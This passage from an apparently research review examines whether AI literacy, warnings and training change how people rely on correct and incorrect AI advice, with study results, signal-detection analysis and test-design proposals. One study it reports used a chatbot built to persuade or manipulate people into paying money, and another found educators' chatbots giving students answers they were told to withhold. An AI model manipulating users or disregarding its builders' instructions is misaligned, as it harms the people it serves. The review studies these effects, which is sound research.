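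The same problem affects a result from He and colleagues, who gave some participants a tutorial that showed them their mistakes. People who had misjudged their scores then estimated them more accurately, but those who had first underestimated themselves fell from 73% of answers right to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made these people feel superior to the AI. They may also have done unusually well on the first six questions partly by luck, in which case their scores would probably have fallen without the tutorial. Overall, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

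### Being willing to think and to check

Some people may catch more errors because they like thinking hard. Researchers usually measure this with the need for cognition scale. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) includes an item about avoiding situations that are likely to require thinking in depth, and people who disagree with such statements score high.

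The evidence on need for cognition is mixed. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which people high in this trait accepted less wrong advice, but Pitts and colleagues found almost no relationship among programming students. An experiment by Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, suggests one reason the results might differ.

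Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. (In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.) Two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People without the chatbot got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. When participants consulted it and it gave a wrong answer, they followed that answer about 80% of the time.

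People with a higher need for cognition did better on the puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong, and they consulted it less often. When they did consult it, they weren't clearly less likely to follow a wrong answer (*p* = .41), although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference. The trait may therefore help people mainly by leading them to work alone. If so, it would predict little in a study like that of Pitts and colleagues, where everyone saw the AI's suggestions. But a result from *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) counts against this explanation: need for cognition didn't predict how often people used AI, whereas optimism about AI did.

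Scores on a two-minute reasoning test were more clearly related to reliance. People who scored higher were much less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers after asking for its help. Reasoning ability is therefore a serious alternative to AI literacy as an explanation for good reliance, since it probably also helps people answer multiple-choice questions about AI. But it might matter less for an invented council report, because nobody can tell that the report is fake by reasoning alone.

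Even people who enjoy thinking have limited time. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a model in which people weigh the benefit of using an AI's suggestion against the mental effort involved. On this view, checking is worthwhile when:

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × harm avoided > cost of checking

AI literacy could improve a person's estimate of the first two terms, but it doesn't change the harm and has little effect on the time and effort required. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people spent about 6 or 7 seconds on each comment when they saw only the AI's label and 10 to 13 seconds when they also got an explanation. The explanations didn't significantly improve their accuracy, so people who skipped them would have saved time and lost little accuracy, regardless of how much they knew about AI.

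### Conditions that affect nearly everyone

The situation can also change how people rely on AI, sometimes by more than any known trait does. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. They picked questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so that following its advice would rarely help.

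In one of the experiments, people without AI said they didn't know or left the answer blank 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask for AI advice. Across the conditions with no money at stake, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when people could ask for AI advice. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it.

Marcoccia and colleagues then tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". The table shows the experiment in which participants were reminded of these payments with every question.

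| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payments | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payments | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payments | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payments | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Some people must have given up right answers for the AI's wrong ones, because the share of right answers fell from 28% to 11%. If people had used the AI only where they would otherwise have said "I don't know", that share would have stayed the same or risen.

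The payments helped a little. People asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. But under this payment rule, people with AI would have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without it. They would have lost nothing by declining every question. When AI advice appeared automatically in another experiment, payments again raised accuracy, from 7% to 14%, but raised "I don't know" answers only from 1% to 7%.

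These participants' trust in the AI may have been reasonable, because nobody had told them it was nearly always wrong on these questions, and chatbots are often right about films. Several newer models the researchers checked frequently answered all but the hardest question correctly. The experiments show how strongly people defer to an AI whose reliability they don't know, but not how they would treat one they had seen fail.

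Circumstances also affected how the quiz teams relied on AI. When one of their two AI systems agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other system's right answer 64.5% of the time, even though such failures were rare overall. Gor and colleagues found that, over a few rounds, teams became much better at choosing between the AI systems when the systems disagreed. That improvement could come from experience with those particular systems, which a general AI literacy test wouldn't measure, although the question themes also changed between rounds.

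When the situation strongly affects how people behave, it is harder to predict their behaviour from any test of individual differences. If 97% of responses are attempts to answer, people hardly differ in how often they say "I don't know", so even a perfect measure of caution would have little variation to predict. In the experiment where such answers fell from 44% to 3%, access to AI explained about 31% of the variance in how often people gave them, by our calculation from the test statistic. Scores on the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, the best questionnaire predictor of error detection, explained 6% of the variance in that outcome. This comparison is rough, because the outcomes differ and the researchers designed the film questions to produce a large effect.

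Individual differences can persist despite a large average effect. If a misleading AI lowered everyone's accuracy by the same amount, the most careful people would still be the most accurate. Shaw and Nave found that people's accuracy still varied with their trust in AI and their reasoning scores when the chatbot was wrong. Researchers therefore have to check whether a literacy score predicts reliance within each set of conditions. A score that predicts who catches errors in a quiet room, with AI available on request, may not predict who catches them at work, with a deadline and AI suggestions already on the screen.

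### The regression that would settle the matter

To find out whether AI literacy adds anything, researchers could measure all these traits in the same people and record which right and wrong AI advice they accept. They would then fit this regression, with every variable in standard deviations:

*d′* = *β*₁(AI literacy) + *β*₂(subject knowledge) + *β*₃(calibration) + *β*₄(need for cognition) + *β*₅(reasoning ability) + error

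The coefficient of interest, *β*₁, is the expected difference in d′ between two people who are one standard deviation apart on an AI literacy test but equal on everything else. A second regression, with the criterion as the outcome, would show whether AI literacy is associated with general wariness instead.

The score's incremental validity follows from *β*₁:

added variance explained = *β*₁² × (1 − share of variance in AI literacy that the other predictors explain)

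If *β*₁ were .20 and the other predictors explained 30% of the variance in AI literacy, adding the literacy test would increase the explained variance in d′ by .04 × .70, or 2.8 percentage points. If all five predictors together explained 25% of the variance in d′, a study would need a little over 200 people for an 80% chance of detecting the test's contribution.

The study would need to measure AI literacy with a knowledge test rather than a self-rating scale, and to test people's knowledge of the subject the AI gives advice on. It should measure calibration on separate questions answered without AI, as Caplin and colleagues did. All the controls need to be reliable, or their effects could be wrongly attributed to literacy, as the effect of numeracy was to financial knowledge in the earlier example. Researchers could also randomly assign people to different conditions, such as with and without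 payments, and test whether *β*₁ differs between them. Caplin and colleagues used the same approach to test whether calibration mattered more with AI than without it.

No published study appears to have run this regression. The table shows how close four studies came.

| Study | AI literacy | Other predictors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Tested and self-rated | Chart reading, performance without AI | Total score with a chatbot |
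| Pitts and colleagues | Self-rated | Self-rated programming knowledge, confidence, need for cognition | Right and wrong advice accepted |
| Caplin and colleagues | Not measured | Ability, calibration, reasoning | Accuracy with AI |
| Shaw and Nave | Not measured | Need for cognition, reasoning, trust in AI | Answers when the AI was right and wrong |

A more recent study of reliance, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), also measured AI literacy only by self-ratings, in an exploratory analysis of 121 people. Shaw and Nave's design could supply most of what is missing if researchers added a knowledge test and a measure of calibration. It would also need many more than seven puzzles per person. People consulted the chatbot on only about half of them, and two or three pieces of wrong advice are too few to estimate anyone's d′.

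## Whether teaching AI literacy changes reliance

Jacobs and colleagues (2021) found that clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched an AI's recommendation than clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with it. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites this finding as evidence that AI literacy reduces overreliance. But the finding doesn't show that a course in machine learning would reduce overreliance, because the clinicians who knew about machine learning may also have differed in ways a course wouldn't change, such as being more experienced or more inclined to question anyone's advice.

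Researchers can get around this problem by choosing at random who gets a lesson. If the groups are large, people with and without the lesson will have about the same experience and natural caution on average. If the taught group then behaves differently by more than chance would explain, the lesson is the cause.

Trials of AI literacy teaching, like those of financial education, also have to record what people do after the lesson, because higher scores don't guarantee better behavior. The office worker, for example, pasted the invented report into her application on the day of her training.

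### A text that made pupils more suspicious

Puppart and Aru randomly assigned Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts about ChatGPT, and analysed results from 36 of them. The control text briefly introduced what ChatGPT is good for. The full text also explained how ChatGPT predicts the next word, how to write prompts, what mistakes it makes (with screenshots) and how to use it wisely. Pupils took a little over four minutes to read the full text.

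Everyone then got eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Pupils said whether they would use each answer, and if not, tried to solve the puzzle themselves.

| | Full text (19 pupils) | Introduction only (17 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right advice rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.37 | 0.73 |
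| Criterion (*c*) | 0.15 | 0.51 |

The last two rows are calculated from the group averages, as they were for the programming students. The pupils given the full text accepted less of both the correct and the incorrect advice, and their lower d′ does not suggest that they were better at telling the two apart. They handled 57% of the advice correctly, compared with 62.5% for the pupils who read only the introduction.

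Puppart and Aru doubt that the text caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because an aversion should also have reduced overreliance. But an aversion may have done so. If the text had lowered the criterion from 0.51 to 0.15 and left d′ at 0.73, pupils would have accepted about 42% of the wrong advice and rejected about 30% of the right advice. In a group of 19, the observed figures of 49% and 37% could differ from these by chance. *Striking the balance between fake and real* (2023) starts from a similar concern in media literacy research, that warnings about misinformation may also make people suspicious of accurate information.

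Almost all of this result is uncertain because the study had so few pupils. The rise in underreliance was statistically significant (*p* = .025), but the fall in overreliance was not, and its 95% interval runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. The reported *p*-value of .236 for that fall fits a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about .47. A study would need around 500 pupils for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of the size observed. The difference in d′ is about as large as its standard error, so the text may not have harmed pupils' judgement.

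Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils who read the full text in under 30 seconds. This removed careless readers from only one group, which should have made the text look more effective than it was.

The task gave pupils little chance to use what they had read. The text advised them to ask ChatGPT the same question several times and to ask for its reasoning, but they had only a screenshot of its answer. It also warned them, correctly, that ChatGPT can get maths and logic wrong, but this applied equally to all eight puzzles, so it couldn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Many pupils also couldn't solve the puzzles. Pupils rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then found the right one only 22 times (32%). Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. A pupil who can't solve a puzzle has little basis for judging ChatGPT's solution, however much she knows about language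 models.

Some of the underreliance may not have been a mistake either. A pupil who said no because she wanted to try the puzzle first counted as rejecting ChatGPT's advice. The full text she had read ended with the statement that ChatGPT is "not a replacement for thinking".

Pupils who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, so a school that evaluated the lesson with a questionnaire would have considered it a success.

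### A workshop with practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, the classroom study in which pupils' self-ratings predicted neither their conduct nor their performance, had a more encouraging result for training. It studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at one French school, 76 of whom had taken a two-hour workshop. The workshop first covered how language models work and fail. In small groups, pupils then predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory response, tried it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or continued the conversation.

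Two days later, all the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts were good, and three left out information the chatbot needed. The pupils weren't told that some prompts were incomplete.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Good prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Follow-up question asked after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
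| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The trained pupils accepted clearly fewer poor prompts and only slightly fewer good ones, whereas the Estonian pupils just rejected more of everything. The trained pupils' average d′ for telling good prompts from poor ones was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the untrained pupils, though this difference could be due to chance (*p* = .15). The researchers suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on a problem they had noticed, since d′ predicted final scores among the trained pupils but not reliably among the untrained ones.

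These measures cover how pupils manage a conversation with a chatbot, not whether they can recognise a wrong answer. The study's closest measure of appropriate reliance was pupils' judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct. The trained pupils' judgements depended more on whether the prompt had been good (*p* = .012), which suggests better judgement. But the comparison covers only prompts that pupils had accepted, and the trained pupils had rejected more of the poor ones, so the two groups were judging somewhat different sets of answers.

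Timetables determined which classes attended the workshop, so the assignment wasn't random, and nobody measured the pupils' ability in science beforehand. If one class had a better science teacher, all its pupils might have done better for that reason, and the statistical tests don't account for this. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test. The difference in follow-up questions is probably too large to be luck alone, but differences between classes could explain part of it.

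The workshop barely changed pupils' self-ratings. In Estonia, a lesson raised self-ratings without improving conduct, and in France, conduct improved while self-ratings hardly moved.

### Warnings

Puppart and Aru had reason to expect a short text to work because, by their account, earlier ones had. Chiang and Yin (2021) reduced overreliance with a brief text warning people that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. Morrill and Noetel (2023) reduced both overreliance and underreliance with a five-minute text on AI literacy. Bo and colleagues (2024) found that disclaimers, such as a reminder to verify a language model's output, also reduced both.

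More recent experiments show that such effects can be unstable. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to imagine that they were clinicians and to classify pictures of tissue by whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled 60 pictures and mislabelled ten, all with the same 60–40 mix of colours. The table shows how often people misclassified those ten pictures.

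| Experiment | People | Given a warning | Not given a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 175 | 13% | 29% |
| 2: AI systems can be biased and make errors | 198 | 17% | 30% |
| 3: the same warning as in experiment 2 | 243 | 32% | 35% |

A third group in the first experiment read that 80% of the recommendations were correct. This group misclassified 20% of the pictures. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy, but the difference between the groups given those two messages wasn't statistically significant.

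The third experiment repeated the second and added a group that never had AI advice. That group misclassified 4% of the pictures. With the AI on, the warning made no significant difference, and people who had read it still made eight times as many errors as people working alone. If we combine the two experiments, giving more weight to the more precise one, the general warning reduced errors by roughly 9 percentage points, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

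Vicente and Matute also argue that the warning in the third experiment protected people after the AI was switched off. Working on their own, people who had used the AI without the warning still made its mistake in 24% of cases, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never had AI advice. Only the unwarned group differed significantly from the group without AI. But testing whether the warning worked requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups, and they didn't differ significantly from each other.

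The warnings didn't seem to make people reject good advice. In the second experiment, the AI correctly labelled the pictures with the opposite mix of colours, and both groups misclassified about 6% of them. This is probably because people who doubted a label could easily check it by looking at the cells. A warning helps only if people can check the AI's answer, and the Estonian pupils who doubted ChatGPT often couldn't solve the puzzles themselves.

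### Teaching people which answers to doubt

A general warning also leaves people to work out where an AI is likely to fail. Two studies tried to teach people this directly.

*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Some saw a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. On a five-point scale, participants' intention to ask it risky questions, which would normally need a clinician's interpretation, averaged 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the control group. Their intention to ask lower-risk questions didn't change.

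This is the pattern we would hope for from training, since people became more cautious only where caution made sense. But the trial measured people's intentions, not what they went on to ask, and people who have just watched an animation about risky questions can easily guess which answer the researchers would like. The trial also didn't test how well people judge the reply when they do ask a risky question.

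In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught people about one model's weaknesses. They were following up a study by Mozannar and colleagues (2023), who described patterns in AI systems' mistakes and taught them to users. After this teaching, Mozannar's participants classified images more accurately with an AI's help, but they didn't answer exam questions more accurately with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

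Stringham and colleagues suspected that accuracy was the wrong outcome to measure, because a person can realise that the AI is probably wrong and still have no better answer. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions, taught them the model's strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at anticipating the model's errors (*p* = .0009).

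There was no untaught group, though, and people saw the same questions twice, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time to think. Most of the participants were also doctoral students in language technology or their friends. The results for separate subjects are more informative:

| Subject of the question | Right about the AI before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 13% | 87% |
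| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

People did much worse on some subjects after the lesson, apparently because they applied descriptions of the model's weaknesses to questions the descriptions didn't fit, a mistake that only specific lessons can cause.

Lessons on a model's weaknesses also go out of date. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school maths problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. They found five for GPT-3.5 and only one for the later GPT-4o. By that standard, a lesson that taught the five weaknesses of GPT-3.5 would have been wrong about at least four of them for GPT-4o.

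### Resisting an AI that tries to persuade

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a more active kind of lesson on 274 American adults. In a tutorial of about 15 minutes, people played the part of a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating example answers, and choosing between responses according to a reward. The tutorial also covered how such models persuade and manipulate. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

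Each person then talked to a chatbot that encouraged them to donate to a charity, asked them for money without naming a cause, or recommended certain hotels. People who had taken the tutorial had 42% lower odds of complying with the chatbot (*p* = .045). If 50 in every 100 untrained people complied, about 37 in every 100 trained people would. The 95% interval is wide, from 4% to 65% lower odds. The money was not real, although the researchers told people to behave as if it were.

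The success rate fell in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues accept that the tutorial may have made people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether manipulative or legitimate. They also see signs of discernment. For example, among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause. But only about a third of the untrained group paid that chatbot anything, so this comparison rests on very few people. These decisions are also hard to score as appropriate reliance, because declining to give to charity isn't an error.

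The study tested whether higher AI literacy was the reason for the change in behavior. People who took the tutorial rated their AI literacy about 4 points higher on a scale from 10 to 70. But these ratings didn't predict who resisted the chatbot (*p* = .72) and explained essentially none of the tutorial's effect, so the increase in self-rated literacy doesn't seem to have caused the change. Because the study relied on self-ratings, it leaves open whether knowledge made the difference.

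### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies that observed people's decisions after a lesson or warning.

| Study | Content | Practice | Delay before test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | How ChatGPT works and fails, prompting | None | None | More right advice rejected |
| *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* | How chatbots work and fail, checking prompts and answers | In small groups | Two days | Fewer poor prompts accepted, more follow-up questions |
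| Vicente and Matute | A warning of one or two sentences | None with the AI | None | Fewer of the AI's errors copied in two experiments out of three |
| Stringham and colleagues | One model's strengths and weaknesses | Part of the teaching method | None | Errors anticipated better overall, worse in some subjects |
| Fan and colleagues | How language models learn and persuade | Role-play | None | Less persuasion, including by a charity |

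Practice may explain why some lessons changed behaviour, but it can't be essential, because a sentence or two was enough in two of the warning experiments. The French pupils and the people who played a language model did an activity during their lesson and behaved differently afterwards, while the Estonian pupils only read.

The fit between the lesson and the task seems at least as important. The French pupils practised revising prompts and asking follow-up questions, and the researchers then counted how often they did so on different subject matter. The Estonian pupils read about prompting but then had no chance to write a prompt. It also mattered whether people could check the AI for themselves, as they could with the coloured cells.

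The studies also differ in whether they could have detected harm. A lesson that makes people suspicious of everything will look successful if researchers count only how often people accept wrong advice. If Puppart and Aru had used a much larger sample and included no right answers from ChatGPT, they might have reported that their text reduced overreliance by 7 percentage points. The figure for follow-up questions in France covers only poor prompts, so it doesn't show whether trained pupils also asked needless questions after good prompts.

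Chance might explain the split in results. The Estonian study is so small that a much larger trial of the same text could find a useful fall in overreliance, or no effect at all. Delay doesn't explain the split, because the study with the longest delay had one of the better results.

These explanations are guesses because the studies differ in so many ways. A trial could distinguish between them by giving the same lesson with and without practice, then testing everyone on some problems they can check and some they can't. For now, schools have better evidence for workshops than for handouts, but that evidence comes from one school and a test given two days later.

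### What people do long after a course

Two days is a short follow-up for a lesson meant to last years, especially as the effects of financial education faded within months. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 87 university educators for much longer, though without a comparison group. The educators took a nine-week online course that taught them to recognise AI's limitations, write prompts and evaluate its answers. They built 214 chatbots for their own work, and the researchers analysed a year and a half of messages to and from these chatbots, more than 17,000 in total.

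Most of the educators tested their chatbots, but usually in the way a cooperative student would use them. Their tests covered 91% of the ordinary uses that later came up, but only six of the 23 cases in which users tried to misuse a chatbot, for example by getting it to write their assignment or give them the answers. Only 14% of the chatbots went through repeated rounds of testing and revision.

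In 92% of the cases where a chatbot gave students the answers outright, its builders had instructed it not to. Few of them had checked whether the instruction worked. This is the same mistake the office worker made, even though the builders had spent weeks studying how to evaluate AI output.

More testing alone might not have helped much. Among the 36 chatbots that reached students or other users, those whose builders had tested them more didn't fail less often, perhaps because the extra tests repeated the same ordinary uses. Xiao and colleagues recommend teaching educators to test for the kinds of misuse that earlier chatbots ran into. They can't tell whether the course made educators more careful, so they plan to have the next group build a chatbot before the teaching starts.

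## What a behaviourally validated measure would need

To find out whether a lesson or a test score is linked to safer use of AI, researchers need a reliable measure of how people use it. Most researchers have built a task for a single experiment, so we don't know whether the people who caught the most errors would also do so on another task or a month later. Scores on a behaviourally validated measure would predict what people do with AI output in their own work. Nobody has such a measure yet, but researchers have tested several of its components, including in computer security, where a similar problem came up earlier.

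### Separating ability with AI from ability alone

Someone who gets good results with a chatbot may simply be good at the subject. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) tested whether working well with AI is a separate ability. They used data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot running either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Their statistical model accounts for question difficulty and gives each person two scores, one for working alone and one for working with the chatbot.

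This model predicted people's answers clearly better than a model with a single ability. Ability without AI and ability with AI correlated at .34, so the first accounted for about 12% of the differences in the second. Among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three, the correlation was .64, or 41% of the differences. Both figures leave room for a distinct ability, but at .64 an ordinary test of the subject would already predict much of people's ability with AI. Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individuals, because three questions are too few to rank anyone.

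Riedl and Weidmann score people's work with AI by their right answers, so the score combines catching the chatbot's errors with asking it good questions. They also applied their methods to the experiment by Bansal and colleagues that included the law school questions. Its 1,621 participants either worked alone or saw an AI's advice but could not converse with it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. On some tasks, people differed almost as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in their own judgement. Riedl and Weidmann therefore expect a person's accuracy with such advice to change with the AI's error rate.

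In the chatbot data, by contrast, people did better with the chatbot than alone, even on questions it couldn't solve by itself. The questions and AI systems also differed, so conversation may not fully explain the contrast. But a test that gives people fixed advice could miss errors they would have found by questioning the chatbot.

### A scenario test for Navy trainees

Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025, *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*) compared a knowledge test with practical work during a US Navy robotics training programme. They started from AILIT, dropped 17 questions as obscure, outdated or off topic, and wrote 13 new ones. One dropped question implied that people could recognise an AI by its failure to understand ironic remarks.

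The programme ended with a competition between trainees and a small group who hadn't taken the training. Competitors photographed scenes to train a robot to detect intruders, explained their choices in writing, and trained an image recognition model. They also answered multiple-choice questions about realistic situations. In one, engineers had written vague maintenance reports such as "mechanical issue", and competitors had to recognise that an AI model for predicting landing gear failures might struggle to learn from them. The table shows how scores on the two tests correlated with the practical tasks.

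| Practical task | Revised knowledge test | Scenario questions |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one's choices | .24 | .70 |
| Collecting and organising images | .51 | .39 |
| Training the recognition model | .43 | .61 |

Bogart and colleagues conclude that the scenario questions were the better measure of applied AI literacy. That may be right, but the correlations come from only ten people. With so few, a correlation must reach about .63 to be statistically significant. Only the .70 does, and its 95% interval runs from about .13 to .92. Bogart and colleagues also write that the knowledge test was the better predictor of the written explanations, but their own figures show the opposite.

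Scores did not rise significantly on either version of the knowledge test after the AI training, but they did rise on short quizzes about the course. The knowledge test may not have measured what trainees had learned. But trainees took identical quizzes before and after each unit, so they may have done better partly because they remembered the questions.

The study gives some support for testing people on situations from their own jobs. It can't show that the scores predict appropriate reliance, because none of the three practical tasks required anyone to accept or reject an AI's answer.

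### What security researchers found

Researchers in computer security have more experience of comparing questionnaire answers with behaviour. On the Security Behavior Intentions Scale (SeBIS), people report their habits in four areas. Egelman, Harbach and Peer (2016), in *Behavior ever follows intention?*, tested each part of the scale against a matching behaviour. People who scored high on awareness were better at identifying a phishing website. High scores on the other three parts were associated with creating stronger passwords, installing updates and locking one's phone.

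Parsons, Calic and colleagues (2017) found a similar result with another security questionnaire, the HAIS-Q. Among 112 students, those with higher scores did better in a laboratory phishing experiment. AI literacy researchers could test their scales against behaviour in the same way, for example by comparing people's ratings for evaluating AI output with the number of errors they catch, and their ratings for ethics with how they handle private data.

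But even a behavioural task may not predict what people do in daily life. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, gave a phishing detection task to people in a long-running study that logged their computer activity. Performance on the task correlated with SeBIS scores, but not with the malicious software, files and web addresses in the logs.

The task may have measured how well people spot phishing when they are looking for it, rather than whether they look. Or the logs may have been a poor test, since infections also depend on a computer's protection and on which sites its owner visits. If Canfield and colleagues had stopped at the correlation between the task and the questionnaire, they would have seen no sign of either problem.

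Asking people what they do is easier than logging it, but their answers are often inaccurate. *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017) reports a six-week field study of 122 people in which self-reports correlated with recorded behaviour for only a few habits, mostly ones that require a specific, regular action. Checking a doubtful sentence from a chatbot is neither specific nor regular, so people probably don't remember it well.

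A broader questionnaire may help a little. *A High Coverage Cybersecurity Scale Predictive of User Behavior* (Sawaya, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents a 20-question scale covering five areas of security and compares it with SeBIS in 672 people. The study used browser data to check whether they cleared their browsing history, kept different activities in separate browsers or profiles, and updated their operating systems. The new scale predicted these behaviours 6% to 9% more accurately than SeBIS on a standard measure. The paper also describes earlier work in which SeBIS was about 20% less accurate than records of past behaviour at predicting who would visit malicious websites. A questionnaire may therefore add little where an employer already has records of how staff use AI.

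### Building the task

A test for office staff could recreate the case of the office worker with the invented council report. Each person gets a half-finished funding application, a set of chatbot replies, and access to the council's website and a few other sources. Some replies contain an invented report or a wrong figure, and the rest are right. Each person then decides what to put in the application. The researchers count how many wrong replies each person used and how many right ones they discarded, then calculate d′ and the criterion to separate good judgement from general suspicion.

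The wrong replies should sound as confident as the right ones. Peh and colleagues also advise placing true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that someone who rejects whatever looks odd loses marks.

It helps to score whether people notice a problem separately from whether they act on it, because someone who doubted the council report but used it anyway may need more time or a stricter manager, while someone who never doubted it needs to learn what to check. *Quantifying phishing susceptibility for detection and behavior decisions* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2016) applied signal detection theory separately to deciding whether an email was phishing and deciding what to do with it. Putting a question such as "Is this right?" beside every AI reply would put people on guard, so researchers should ask only after people have handed in their work.

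People taking the test must be able to check the chatbot's replies, and checking should take some effort, as it does at work. The test can record which sources each person opened and which figures they changed. These actions are easier to score consistently than how well someone talks to a chatbot. Riedl and Weidmann rated how far people's messages took account of what the chatbot knew, and a single human rater's scores had a reliability of only .13. Reaching .80 would take about 27 such raters, according to the Spearman-Brown formula.

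Records of conversations can still be informative. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, had people solve board game puzzles with a chatbot and then similar ones without it. People who explained their thinking to the chatbot did better on the later puzzles (a correlation of .36), and people who asked it directly for solutions did worse (−.22). But Li and colleagues gave the chatbot the best move in advance to keep its advice accurate, so they couldn't learn which habits help people catch errors.

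The errors should also differ in how much harm they would do, and the score should weight the serious ones more heavily. An invented legal requirement could get the funding application rejected, while a small mistake in a bus timetable probably wouldn't.

### How many errors to plant

Suppose a person would catch half of a chatbot's wrong replies in the long run. On a test with four wrong replies, her measured detection rate has a standard error of √(.5 × .5 ÷ 4), or .25. She has an even chance of catching one or three, and so scoring 25% or 75%. The table shows how many replies a test needs for more precise scores.

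| Wrong replies | Standard error | Total replies if 5% are wrong | Total replies if 50% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | .25 | 80 | 8 |
| 10 | .16 | 200 | 20 |
| 25 | .10 | 500 | 50 |
| 100 | .05 | 2,000 | 200 |

If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time in ordinary use, a realistic test with 25 wrong replies would need 500 replies, which few people would finish. If half the replies are wrong, 50 are enough, but people will soon notice and start checking everything. Their scores would then show how well they check when they expect errors, but not whether they would decide to check when nothing seems wrong, which they also have to do in ordinary work.

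Researchers can include more errors in a test by scoring each claim separately. With 25 replies of ten claims each, an error rate of 10% gives 25 errors. The number of errors should vary between replies, or people will learn to look for exactly one in each. Claims in the same reply aren't independent, since a person who opens the source to check one claim will probably see the others. Peh and colleagues recommend treating questions that share material as one unit, which reduces the effective length of the test.

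Researchers could also test whether an unrealistically high error rate changes who does well. A few hundred people could take two versions several weeks apart, in random order, one with 10% of claims wrong and the other with 40%. If the same people do well on both, researchers can use the shorter 40% version with more confidence. If they don't, the 40% version measures something different from the 10% version.

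The number of wrong replies each person sees matters less when researchers only need a group average. If 200 people each see four and differ moderately in skill, the standard error of the group's average detection rate is only about 2 percentage points. A short test could therefore help a school evaluate a course, though it would be far too imprecise to certify a pupil.

### When people can use a live AI

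Fixed AI replies make it easy to compare test takers, but at work people can ask follow-up questions, give the AI more information or ask it to check its own answer. A test can allow this by giving people a live chatbot. However, the chatbot may do the whole task, so a person could pass just by pasting in the instructions and copying out the result.

Peh and colleagues call the chance of passing in this way the AI floor, and write it as *c*. They assume that a person who can do the human part of a task passes, and that a person who can't falls back on copying. If *F*(*θ*) is the chance that a person of ability *θ* can do the human part, the chance of passing is:

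*P*(*θ*) = *F*(*θ*) + [1 − *F*(*θ*)] × *c* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *F*(*θ*)

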